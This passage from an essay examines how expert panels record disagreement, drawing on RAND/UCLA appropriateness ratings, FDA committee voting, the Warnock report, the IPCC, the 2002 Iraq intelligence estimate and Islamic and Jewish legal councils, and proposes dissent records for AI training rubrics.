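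"Uncertain" also describes both a panel whose nine members all rate 5 and a panel that is deeply split. A single 5 is ambiguous too, since it can mean either that benefits and harms balance or that the member couldn't judge. *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures*, which applied the disagreement test to proposals for improving laboratory research, let experts who couldn't judge answer "don't know" and left those answers out of the calculation. In *An international RAND/UCLA expert panel to determine the optimal diagnosis and management of burn inhalation injury*, the plastic surgeons said they knew little about airways and ventilation, so the researchers analysed the ten anaesthetists and intensivists separately on those topics. Giving some experts more weight because they are more often right goes further and requires evidence about their accuracy.

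For a rubric, the same procedure would have every expert rate every proposed criterion. A unanimity filter counts a criterion that an expert forgot as rejected, and this procedure would not. Whether experts should rate criteria or whole answers is a separate choice that affects the reward.

### The same questions, a different panel

If the ratings measure something about the question, another panel of similar people should produce similar ratings. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues tested this in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (1998), with three nine-member panels on operations to restore blood flow to the heart and three more on hysterectomy. They drew the members at random from lists of nominees, used quotas to keep the panels comparable, and gave the three panels on each procedure the same scenarios.

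Pairs of panels agreed on whether a heart operation was inappropriate in 94 to 96% of the scenarios. For hysterectomy, the figures were 88, 70 and 74%. Yet kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was almost the same for both procedures, at 0.52 for the heart operations and 0.51 for hysterectomy. This is probably because the heart panels called few operations inappropriate. As with OpenAI's figure for its clinicians, a high percentage of agreement means less when one verdict is much more common than the other.

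The heart panels agreed more closely on which operations were necessary, with agreement of 92 to 93% and a kappa of 0.83. The hysterectomy panels didn't rate necessity. Experts may find it easier to agree on what a doctor must offer than on what she must not do, but one procedure is weak evidence for that.

Small differences between panels grew when Shekelle and colleagues applied the ratings to real patients. The share of operations that counted as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on which panel's criteria they used, so the strictest panel would have judged about twice as many inappropriate as the most lenient. The share that counted as necessary varied by only 20%. They called the method "far from perfect" and advised against using its criteria alone to direct the care of individual patients. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so training one on such ratings comes close to the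 use they warned against.

Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) later reviewed methodological studies of the method and reached a more favourable conclusion, stated in their title, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*. Shekelle was a co-author, so the difference probably reflects what the ratings are used for more than a disagreement about the method. A measure can be good enough to compare hospitals but too rough to decide one patient's treatment.

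Fitch and colleagues suspect that the method is most reliable where there is solid evidence to extrapolate from, as there was for heart operations. If they are right, it should be least reliable on normative questions, because no trial can settle them.

Panels can also reach different results because their members differ. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it highest, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors. A panel drawn from one discipline therefore finds more procedures appropriate than a mixed one does. Private rating protects members from one another's influence, but it can't correct for who was invited. A panel of seven jurists who follow Amman and two who follow Makkah would rate "tell the son that his father is dead" as appropriate, without disagreement. A panel with two who follow Amman and seven who follow Makkah would rate it as inappropriate.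 In both cases, whoever chose the panel decided the result, although the calculation makes it look like a measurement.

In medicine, later evidence can sometimes show whether a panel was right. When a panel rated surgery to clear the neck arteries in 1984, researchers had completed only one randomised trial of the operation. Six more trials followed over the next 14 years. They confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios, which covered about 30% of the operations that surgeons were performing, and refuted none. This is good evidence that experts can judge well from limited data, but only factual questions can be checked this way. Independent errors about a fact also tend to cancel out in a large enough group, which is a good reason to count votes. When informed people disagree about values, there may be no error to cancel, and the count mainly reflects who is on the panel.

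### What discussion adds

Doctors on these panels generally agree more after the meeting than before it. That could mean they understand the scenarios better or that they have given in to the other panelists.

Some of the change is plainly correction. A Spanish heart panel in 1996 found 90 possible inconsistencies among roughly 2,000 scenarios, such as rating an operation appropriate for one patient but not for another with a stronger case for it. Most depended on one or two members' borderline ratings. The panel met again and unanimously changed some of the classifications, nearly always towards "appropriate". Such slips seem to be uncommon. Fitch and colleagues cite two studies that found few, including *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* (McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues, 1996), which examined a Dutch panel's two rounds of ratings on 1,126 scenarios.

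The benefit of meeting in person is harder to demonstrate. In one comparison, postal panels agreed with in-person panels about as closely as in-person panels had agreed with one another. Most experiments comparing Delphi with ordinary meetings have favoured Delphi, but they mainly used forecasts and quantities that researchers could check against a known answer.

Discussion can also make a panel more confident without improving its judgment. Social psychologists have found that like-minded people often become more extreme in their views after talking together, which they call group polarization. Jurists who all lean towards Amman might start with ratings of 6 and 7 and finish with 8 and 9, after hearing mostly arguments for a view they already held. Their final ratings would look as if they had reached a firmer agreement through careful thought.

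An organiser might try to prevent this by asking someone to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared such devil's advocates with people who really held the minority view, and found that the real dissenters did more to make their groups think of new solutions. A jurist who follows Makkah will probably be more use to an Amman-leaning panel than a colleague who has agreed to argue that position. Recruiting such a jurist may conflict with Fitch and colleagues' advice to avoid panellists with rigid views on the topic. That advice may suit surgical panels, but on a religious question it could exclude everyone who belongs firmly to one school and leave the panel looking more moderate than the scholars it represents.

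### How FDA committees vote

The best evidence from real expert panels comes from the FDA, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. It takes its hardest cases to committees of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public, usually for a day, and then vote on the FDA's questions. Until the summer of 2007, members voted aloud in turn, and each could explain their vote before the next person spoke. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, collected 38 votes from this period and found that 17 were unanimous.

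The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) describes the risk of "momentum", in which people follow the votes before theirs, perhaps without realising it. A member's comments could also change what the question meant, so that later voters answered a different one. Under the new procedure, a committee settles the question's wording and discusses the matter fully, and then all the members vote at once. Staff read out each name and vote for the record, and members then explain their votes.

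*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the change of procedure to build a statistical model of how often panellists had followed one another's votes. It estimated that about half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. They did so in only about 9% of the votes cast in turn, presumably because earlier voters usually agreed with them anyway.

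*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and finds that the change in voting procedure affected the discussion more than the voting itself. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26% after the change. Discussions also became broader, as measured by how much the words in each meeting's transcript varied in meaning. Members put more of their questions to one another, and speaking time became more equal. Once the researchers accounted for the broader discussion, the voting procedure's own effect on unanimity shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

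Their explanation is that a member who expects to hear other people's votes before casting her own can stay quiet until the voting starts. If everyone votes at once, she has to find out before the vote what her colleagues know.

The committees' advice may have improved as well. Of the drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, companies withdrew 6 of 70 (8.6%) from the earlier period and 5 of 145 (3.4%) from the later one because of safety or effectiveness concerns. Drugs from the later period had spent less time on the market, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for this. Of the drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety notice, 14 of 43 from the earlier period later received one, against 6 of 68 from the later period. This difference remained statistically significant after the adjustment. The committees recommended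 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so greater strictness doesn't explain these differences. These figures leave out good drugs that committees wrongly turned down, which nobody can count.

Every committee switched at the same time, so the researchers had no comparison group that kept the old procedure. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years. The findings on discussion held when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the change, and when they compared meetings with the same chair. These checks make a coincidence less likely but don't rule it out.

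Simultaneous voting doesn't stop early speakers from shaping a debate. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of an FDA panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005, some of which already used simultaneous votes. Members who spoke later because of where they sat were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted together. If later speakers simply copied earlier ones, they should have joined the majority instead. Perhaps early speakers win over enough colleagues to form a majority before those with other views get their turn. The study covered only votes with a minority, so it left out the unanimous votes, where copying would have been most complete.

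A rating made at home, before anyone has spoken, avoids that problem. The RAND/UCLA method has a different weakness, because panellists see the distribution of their colleagues' ratings before they rate again. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* advises organisations to share information but hold back judgments until everyone has voted. The method is protected because the first ratings are already on paper. An AI developer could keep both rounds and see whose ratings changed. If a jurist went from 3 to 7 after a colleague corrected her reading of the Amman resolution, the second rating is better. If she can't give a reason for the change, the first may be better.

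Judgments also need not stay private. The FDA rejects secret ballots because it wants to link each opinion to the expert who holds it. Urfalino and Costa add a reason that matters for any panel paid by a company. In 2005 a committee narrowly backed two controversial painkillers, Vioxx and Bextra, and ten of its 32 members were found to have financial ties to drug companies. A secret ballot would have prevented anyone from checking how those ten had voted. A panel can be both independent and accountable if its members record their judgments privately and the organiser publishes them, with names, after everyone has finished.

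FDA officials have since disagreed about whether the committees should vote at all. As commissioner, Robert Califf proposed moving away from what he called "gladiator votes", which reduce a meeting to a yes or no, and towards discussion. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* describes the difficulty a committee on opioids had when it tried this. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that other officials at a February 2024 conference argued for keeping votes because they make the committees' deliberations clearer.

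FDA panels were still voting in July 2026, when one narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that there was little substantive evidence that the peptides were safe or effective. A narrow vote shows the agency that the experts were divided. To learn why, the agency has to rely on the discussion and any explanations members chose to add, since the 2008 guidance lets members explain their votes but doesn't require it.

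## Majority findings with a published dissent

A panel can let the majority decide and have the dissenting members publish their reasons next to the decision. The developer then learns what the dissenters objected to, which a vote count alone doesn't show. If seven jurists follow Amman and two follow Makkah, the developer still gets one ruling to build a rubric from, along with the two jurists' reasons for rejecting it.

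A dissenter who can publish her own reasons doesn't have to delay the panel or sign something she doesn't believe. The main drawback is that the majority has less reason to answer her.

Later panels can also use the losing argument. In 1896 Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only dissenter when the US Supreme Court upheld a law that segregated train passengers by race. Lawyers who challenged segregation half a century later could start from his published reasons. Similarly, a panel that reviews an AI company's rubrics in three years could start from an earlier panel's dissent, if someone had kept it.

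### The Warnock Committee

In 1982 the British government asked a committee of sixteen people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, for advice on test-tube fertilisation and research on human embryos. Its members included doctors, lawyers and a theologian, and most of their questions were normative. They reported in July 1984. According to the government's summary for the House of Commons (Hansard, 1984), their main recommendations included requiring scientists to have a licence for embryo research and to stop research on each embryo by the 14th day after fertilisation. A new statutory body with many lay members would issue the licences. The committee also recommended that Parliament legislate against agencies that arranged surrogate pregnancies.

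The report ended with three signed expressions of dissent. Wendy Greengross and David Davies thought the majority was too strict on surrogacy, and wanted the new body to be able to license non-profit agencies. Three other members opposed all research on embryos. Four members, including Greengross, accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but not on embryos created for research. The recommendation to allow the creation of embryos for research therefore had the support of only nine of the sixteen members.

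In October, a minister told the House of Lords that the members had been divided over surrogacy and some aspects of research (Hansard, 1984). He said this was why the government was allowing a period of public debate and consultation until the end of the year.

One speaker in a Commons debate that November, also in Hansard (1984), overlooked the split. The speaker defended research on specially created embryos by saying that the committee's members had heard the evidence of "the whole scientific world" and concluded that such research was necessary, but seven of them had concluded the opposite. The speaker also accused a Church of England group of "dodging the issue" because it would allow research only on spare embryos, a position that four of the committee's members shared.

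Hammond Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos and Evidence*, describes the Warnock report as the basis of British legislation on the subject. Parliament followed the majority on embryo research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 allowed licensed research up to 14 days, including on embryos created for research. The law on surrogacy was closer to the dissent by Greengross and Davies. The majority had wanted to outlaw both profit-making and non-profit agencies, but the Surrogacy Arrangements Act 1985 banned only the commercial ones. Ministers may have had their own reasons for stopping there, so the dissent may not fully explain the outcome.

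Parliament could see from the dissents which recommendations the whole committee supported and which had a bare majority, and could read the opposing case in the words of members who had heard the same evidence. This was useful even though later events can't show which side was right about the moral status of an embryo.

### Who may dissent, and in what form

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, has the clearest written rule. It has up to fifteen members and tries to adopt its opinions by consensus. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021), when the group has to vote, a simple majority decides. Members who voted against or abstained may then attach a named summary of their reasons. The rule covers the group's shorter statements as well as its full opinions. The group issued its latest statement,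 the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, jointly with the Commission's chief scientific advisers in November 2026. The statement calls for stronger testing and human oversight of high-risk AI.

An earlier version of the group's mandate went further, requiring any opinion that was not unanimous to include the dissenting view even if the dissenter had not asked for it. This requirement matters because experts seldom use a right to dissent. NIH's consensus panels, for example, published only three minority opinions in the two decades they allowed them.

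The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, records most disagreement in the agreed text. Its principles (IPCC, 2013) require members to make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they explain the differing views and record them on request. Scientific differences go into the scientific report, and differences over policy or procedure go into the session minutes.

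Under the IPCC's procedures, lead authors must identify competing views that have "significant scientific or technical support" and give the arguments for them. They must also record valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who don't write any of it. They make sure that the authors consider every substantial comment from reviewers, and that an annex describes any significant differences that remain. After publication, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses online.

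These rules haven't made formal dissent common. The summaries that governments approve line by line may carry minority reports, but De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, note that hardly anyone uses the option. They also describe a dispute over the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise, which the climate scientist James Hansen said were too low because the need for consensus had led the authors to discount new and uncertain work on ice sheets. An author who sincerely thinks a view is too weak to mention will leave it out, whatever the procedures require, but dissenters can still present that view in a separate minority report.

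Meta's Oversight Board is a group of outside lawyers, academics and journalists who review the company's decisions about posts and accounts. If its members can't agree, they decide by majority, and the decision describes minority views without naming who holds them. In 2021, the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company had set no end date. A minority wanted Facebook to make suspended users acknowledge their wrongdoing before it let them back. Meta has to respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations but not to minority views. Anonymity protects members from harassment, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether members on either side had a conflict of interest.

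The International AI Safety Report, a newer assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written by about a hundred experts, mostly follows the IPCC in describing disagreements in its main text. Its interim edition of May 2024 also included a short note from a member of its advisory panel, who feared that the report's language made humanity's prospects look bleak whatever anyone did.

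The other is the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which has forty members and first met in March 2026. Governments couldn't agree on detailed rules for it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the resolution that created it didn't even specify how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure. The IPCC leaves such decisions to a meeting of all its member states.

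The panel published a preliminary report that July. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the report's definition of AI, which he describes as the consensus of the forty experts. An international definition from 2019 referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design. The panel's version refers to systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio thinks this wording will make it easier for policymakers to overlook the companies responsible. Whether to mention objectives and designers is partly a normative choice, and it would help readers to know if any member had argued for keeping them in.

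They might also want to know which members. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had admitted to conflicts after Ahmed investigated the panel's ties to people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. If dissents were published with names, outsiders could compare those ties with the positions members took.

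| Body | Who may dissent | Form | Reasons | Names | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnock Committee | Any member | Signed statement at the end of the report | Given | Yes | None |
| US intelligence estimate, 2002 | Any agency taking part | Note, text box or annex | Given for the main dissents | Agency only | None |
| European Group on Ethics | Members who voted against or abstained | Annexed minority opinion | Required | Yes | None |
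| IPCC | Governments, authors and reviewers | Passage in the text, annex or session record | Required for scientific views | Not required | Authors answer reviewers' comments |
| Oversight Board | Members deciding the case | Passage in the decision | Usually given | No | None to the minority |
| UN panel on AI | Not settled in the founding resolution | – | – | – | – |

Of these procedures, only the IPCC's requires anyone to answer objections, and that requirement covers reviewers' comments before the text is final. Under the others, the majority can publish a dissent and then ignore it.

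### The aluminium tubes

In 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a majority finding on Iraq with a dissent, and the dissent turned out to be right on a point that helped to justify a war. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report, traces the dispute. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium for bombs. The Department of Energy, where the government's main nuclear experts worked, thought they were a poor fit for centrifuges and more likely meant for 81-millimetre rockets. But an Army centre that specialised in conventional weapons thought they were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident and meant that both sides could cite relevant specialists.

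In October 2002 the agencies combined their views in a classified estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and they called its attempts to buy the tubes and other equipment "compelling evidence". The Energy Department agreed about the programme but not about the tubes. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) disagreed about both.

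INR's dissent was a good one by the standards of the other procedures. It came directly after the main findings, and the first of those findings referred readers to it. INR named the claim it rejected and gave its reasons: Iraq wanted very large numbers of tubes, had tested them in ways that didn't suggest centrifuges, and had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret. INR also said that persuasive evidence of a coherent effort to restart the programme was missing.

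After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq hadn't tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. They concluded that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. INR had still judged that Iraq was making at least a limited nuclear effort, so it was closer to the truth than the majority but not entirely right. Its published dissent also didn't dispute the estimate's claims about chemical and biological weapons, most of which were wrong.

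Few people outside the government could have known about the dissent before the war. A week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, the CIA released a public version of the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares this version with the classified one. The public version left out the dissents of INR and the Energy Department, as well as that of the Air Force, which doubted that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. Where agencies disagreed, it used phrases such as "most analysts believe". The CIA also deleted "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, which turned opinions into statements of fact.

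INR also objected to reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. It called them "highly dubious", but the remark was in an annex on page 84, at the end of a discussion of the tubes and about sixty pages after the reports themselves. President Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. That July, reporters asked how he and his national security adviser could have been unaware of INR's doubts. An official replied that they "did not read footnotes in a 90-page document", according to the White House transcript, *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003).

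The answer doesn't cover the dispute over the tubes. The National Journal's *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (2006) reported that a separate summary for the president mentioned that both Energy and State disagreed about them. That dissent seems to have made no difference, even though it was in the president's own summary. The uranium objection was somewhere he was unlikely to look, so better placement might have helped there, but it would not have helped with the tubes.

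The CIA kept telling senior officials that the agencies disagreed, but it suggested that the rocket explanation was an Iraqi "cover story". As *Case Study* points out, this made the centrifuge theory almost impossible to disprove, because evidence against it became evidence of Iraqi deception. The tubes matched, in dimensions and material, those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. If the majority had been required to answer each objection in writing and explain what would change its mind, the weakness of its case might have been harder to miss.

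People remember INR's dissent because it was right, so it is weak evidence of how often dissenters are right. The Army's rocket experts also had specialist knowledge that other agencies lacked, and they were wrong. A developer has good reason to keep a dissent and check it against later evidence, but no reason to assume that the minority knows better.

### Whether visible dissent weakens a finding

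At the July 2003 briefing, the official argued that a president can't be expected to disclose every disagreement among his advisers. For example, a president proposing a $20 billion tax cut wouldn't announce that one adviser had preferred $18 billion. The disagreement with INR and the Energy Department was much bigger, because they disputed evidence that the majority called compelling. Still, a reader who finds fifty objections attached to a panel's ruling can't easily tell which matter. A panel can set a threshold, as the IPCC does when it asks for views with significant support, and start with the objections that would change the ruling.

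Critics of published dissents also fear that opponents will quote the dissent and ignore the finding. De Pryck and Hulme describe how this happens in arguments about climate change. Many of the IPCC's defenders and many of its critics believe that its authority depends on scientists speaking with one voice. These critics therefore treat the existence of a dissenting minority as enough to discredit the whole assessment. Courts and parliaments keep their authority without being unanimous, and supporters of published dissents argue that officially recognised minority views make a body more credible because they show that it gave everyone a fair hearing.

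Experiments offer some support both for and against publishing dissents. In a 2009 study by the political scientists James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott, people were more willing to agree with and accept US Supreme Court decisions described as unanimous. Michael Salamone's survey experiment, published in 2014, found that a dissent could make a ruling easier to accept for people who disliked it, probably because it suggested that someone had argued their side. Those people may matter more to a panel on a contested question, since people who already agree with a ruling need less persuading.

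The results for scientific disagreement are less encouraging. Also in 2014, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans in which even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental policy. The participants were reacting to disagreement about facts, where a split can suggest that the experts haven't finished their work. People may be more tolerant of a split over values, but these experiments didn't test that, and none of them involved a chatbot.

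A loss of trust is also not always bad. De Pryck and Hulme cite an experiment by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, who gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. A reader who saw only one team's answer would have been too confident in it. Similarly, if two of nine jurists reject a ruling, a user who learns this and trusts the ruling slightly less probably understands the situation better.

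Hiding a dissent doesn't prevent selective quotation. The speaker in the 1984 debate left out the minority by attributing a nine-to-seven recommendation to the whole committee, and the CIA's public version did the same by presenting a dispute between agencies as the view of "most analysts". Carnegie could show what the CIA had done only because the government had by then released parts of the classified estimate, including the dissents. A panel can make misuse easier to spot by publishing the ruling, the number of members on each side and the dissent on the same page.

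### What a dissent record needs

Minority reports are usually essays for human readers. The two doctors who dissented from the 1997 mammography statement explained themselves clearly, but a developer who wanted to use their report would first have to work out which lines of a rubric it affected. A dissent record for training data has to make that connection itself. Here is one from a jurist who follows the Makkah council and has lost the vote on the son's question:

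- Item: the son's message about his father, together with the panel's assumption that doctors have confirmed brain death and that the heart is still beating on a ventilator.
- Criterion: "Tells the son that his father is dead in Islamic law", weight 1.0.
- Position: rejects the criterion, and would require the answer to say that the father is not yet dead.
- Reason: the father was certainly alive, and a diagnosis that is open to doubt can't overturn that certainty.
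- What would change her mind: the permanent end of heartbeat and breathing. No brain test would be enough.

The item has to include the panel's assumptions because a dissent may depend on them. A jurist who accepts the Amman ruling but doubts that this hospital has met its conditions would reject the criterion for this patient and accept it for another.

Recording dissent for each criterion also preserves partial agreement. The Energy Department shared the majority's conclusion about Iraq's nuclear programme but rejected its main evidence, the tubes. A record of only the final verdict would have counted the department with the majority and omitted its objection. In the son's case, the jurist supports the criteria on withdrawing life support and talking to the doctors, so the developer has no reason to treat her as an opponent of the whole rubric.

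Instead of a plain yes or no, a member might accept a criterion but give it less weight, or abstain because she lacks the expertise to judge it. The European Group on Ethics lets members explain themselves whether they abstain or vote against, and a panel supervising AI could do the same. Asking members for replacement wording is especially useful, because otherwise a developer would know that the jurist rejects "dead" but not whether she wants the answer to say "not yet dead", report both views or avoid the subject.

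A later panel can use the last field to decide when to reopen the question. If a member writes that a particular study would persuade her, the developer can look for that study. INR came close to doing this in its dissent by identifying the evidence it lacked. The IPCC has a related procedure for alleged mistakes. If its officials and the chapter authors can't agree on a correction, it may publish a "Contested Erratum", a notice that reports the claimed error and leaves it for a later assessment. Members of an ethics panel will often answer that no evidence would change their minds, in which case the developer can stop looking for it.

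Two more fields would deal with problems in the older procedures. One is the dissenter's name, or at least a permanent code that an auditor can match to a declaration of interests. The other is a reply from the majority, which could be just a few sentences if it answered the dissenter's stated reason.

Explaining every dissent takes time. If a benchmark has 5,000 conversations with ten criteria each, and a panel member objects to one criterion in twenty, there will be 2,500 dissents. Experts who had to write a fresh explanation for each would soon start copying and pasting. The developer could ask for full reasons only where a criterion carries a lot of weight, and record only the vote elsewhere. Members could also reuse their reasons. The jurist's objection applies to every question about whether a brain-dead patient has died, so she could write it once and attach it to each criterion it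 affects. If she later changed her mind, the developer could find all the rubrics to review.

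## Juristic councils that accept more than one answer

A dissent record leaves one answer in force. The jurist who follows Makkah can explain her reasoning in full, but the chatbot will still give the son the majority's ruling. Muslim and Jewish jurists have long had another way to handle such a split, which lets people act on either of two opposite rulings by qualified scholars.

Biographers of Malik ibn Anas, an eighth-century jurist in Medina, report that a caliph offered to make Malik's law book binding on the whole empire. Malik declined, saying that the Prophet's companions had settled in different regions and people in each region had built their practice on what those companions taught them. Historians can't be sure the conversation took place, but it illustrates the argument for accepting more than one answer. Sacred texts sometimes support more than one careful reading, and a scholar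 who has studied them thoroughly may follow the reading she finds strongest. A ruler who imposed one reading on everybody would be claiming more certainty than the texts support, and might forbid something that God had left open.

### Recognised disagreement in Islamic law

Most Sunni Muslims follow one of four schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), each named after a scholar of the eighth or ninth century. Most Shia follow the Ja'fari school. The schools differ on details of prayer, marriage and trade, and their members generally accept one another's practice as valid. Jurists call this kind of disagreement *ikhtilaf*.

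A 1985 resolution on zakat, the yearly alms that Muslims owe on their wealth, gives a small example. It addressed whether a lender owes zakat on money she hasn't yet got back. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, the council that later issued the Amman ruling, found that neither the Quran nor the Prophet's example settles this in detail, and that the first generations of Muslims left several answers. The schools also disagreed on the underlying question of whether money that a person could obtain counts as money she has. The council explained these disagreements but still picked a rule. The lender pays every year if the borrower is able and willing to repay. Otherwise, she pays only after she has had the money back for a year.

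Jurists also disagreed about whether such questions have a single right answer. Some held that God has fixed no single ruling on them, so every competent jurist who makes the effort is right. Others held that only one answer is right but nobody can be certain who has found it, and cited a saying of the Prophet that a judge who strives and is right earns two rewards, while one who strives and is wrong earns one. The two theories make little practical difference to the person asking, who may follow a competent jurist under either. A developer could likewise treat two rulings as acceptable without deciding whether only one of them is right.

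Jurists may disagree only within limits. They may not contradict a clear and well-authenticated text or a point on which scholars have reached consensus (*ijma*), so no jurist could validly rule that the five daily prayers are optional. An isolated opinion without serious evidence doesn't count as legitimate disagreement either, however famous its author. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's statute requires it to respect the differences between schools and to refute rulings that have no recognised evidence.

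### How a fiqh academy reaches a ruling

*Ijtihad* is a qualified jurist's utmost effort to derive a ruling from the sources. Sabry (2024), in *Collective Ijtihad*, argues that individuals can no longer do this alone on subjects such as finance and medicine, because most religious scholars have studied little besides religion and need specialists to explain what they are ruling on. He also thinks a group is less likely than one person to overlook something. Finally, he wants to bring order to a field in which practically anyone can claim to be a mufti, a scholar who answers legal questions, and broadcast an answer within minutes.

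One proposal is for councils of jurists and specialists to work together, a practice called collective ijtihad (*ijtihad jama'i*). In *An Introduction to Collective Ijtihad (Ijtihad Jama'i)*, Hasan bases the practice on the claim that jurists never stopped reasoning afresh. He disagrees with historians who think Islamic law became fixed centuries ago.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy had issued 255 resolutions by 2023. Its secretary general starts work on a resolution by announcing research topics and appointing scholars to write papers on them. For technical subjects, he can also call a symposium. The Academy's *Academy News Issue N52* (2025) describes a symposium organised with the Saudi Food and Drug Authority on whether Muslims may eat and trade lab-grown meat, insects and genetically modified animal products. Food experts took part alongside the scholars, and the symposium's recommendations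 were to go to the Academy's council at its next session, in Doha.

The council then debates the papers. Outside experts may speak but not vote. The chair appoints a rapporteur and a committee of voting members to draft the resolution. Under the statute, more than half of the voting members must attend, and a resolution passes with a majority of the votes cast. The chair's vote breaks a tie. Slightly more than a quarter of the voting members can therefore issue a ruling in the whole council's name.

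The International Islamic Fiqh Academy can wait to rule if the research leaves too much open. In 2013 it asked for a special seminar on several questions about cooperative insurance, and at its next session it issued a resolution titled *Continuation of the Research and Study on Cooperative Insurance Issues*.

The statute has no rule about reservations, so a member who loses a vote has no right under it to have his reasons printed with the resolution. The secretariat keeps minutes and the Academy publishes its discussions, so readers can look for objections there. The Central Bank of the UAE is stricter with the committees that check whether banks comply with Islamic law. These committees can also decide by majority, with a casting vote for the chair, but they must record the dissenting member's opinion in their minutes.

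On most questions, a fiqh academy issues one ruling by majority vote. Muslims have more than one ruling to choose from because there are several councils and none can bind everyone. Not all supporters of councils welcome this choice. Sabry counts the elimination of controversy among the benefits of collective ijtihad, and the Academy's own aims include coordinating with other bodies to avoid contradicting one another. A developer who copied only an academy's procedure would get majority rule.

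### Al-Zarqa on insurance

Mustafa al-Zarqa, a Syrian jurist of the Hanafi school, was outvoted on insurance, but his view remained among the recognised opinions. He sat on the fiqh council of the Muslim World League, the body that later issued the Makkah ruling on brain death. The council dates from 1977, according to the League's *Islamic Fiqh Council*. In 1978 it considered commercial insurance, in which a company promises to cover a customer's losses in return for premiums.

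The majority ruled that such insurance was forbidden. Neither side knows at the start how much it will pay or receive, and the majority thought this made the contract too uncertain and too close to gambling. They approved of cooperative insurance, in which members contribute to a fund to help one another, because Islamic law tolerates more uncertainty in a donation than in a sale.

Al-Zarqa recorded his dissent with the decision. He held that insurance is an organised way to share losses, and that people may insure their property, their liability and their lives. He saw no basis for distinguishing commercial from cooperative insurance, since the customers of a commercial insurer also pay for one another's losses. An article on IslamOnline argues similarly that a small mutual scheme is the simple form of insurance, and a company that collects premiums from thousands of people is the developed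 form. *Kontroversi Hukum Asuransi*, an Indonesian study of al-Zarqa's reasoning, explains that he regarded insurance as a new type of contract, which Muslims are free to create. It concludes that Islamic legal theory can support his position.

The other council, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, also ruled against commercial insurance in *Insurance and Reinsurance* (1985), after considering what earlier councils had decided. Even after both rulings, *Kontroversi Hukum Asuransi* lists scholars who permit all insurance as one of three camps, alongside those who forbid all of it and those who allow only social insurance. A shopkeeper who wants to insure his stock can follow a scholar who agrees with al-Zarqa, and most Muslims who disagree would say he had followed a weaker opinion but had not abandoned the law.

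### Why the Mishnah keeps losing opinions

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, opens with three answers to the question of how late a person may recite an evening prayer. Later, in the tractate Eduyot, the rabbis ask why anyone should record a single sage's opinion when the law follows the majority.

The Mishnah gives two opposing reasons for recording minority opinions. The first, in Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5*, is that a later court may prefer the minority opinion and rely on it. According to the same passage, a court may overturn another's decision only if it is greater in both wisdom and number, and commentators dispute whether a recorded minority opinion loosens that condition. The second reason, which Rabbi Judah gives in Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.6*, is that if someone later presents the rejected teaching as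 tradition, people can tell him whose opinion he heard and that the sages refuted it.

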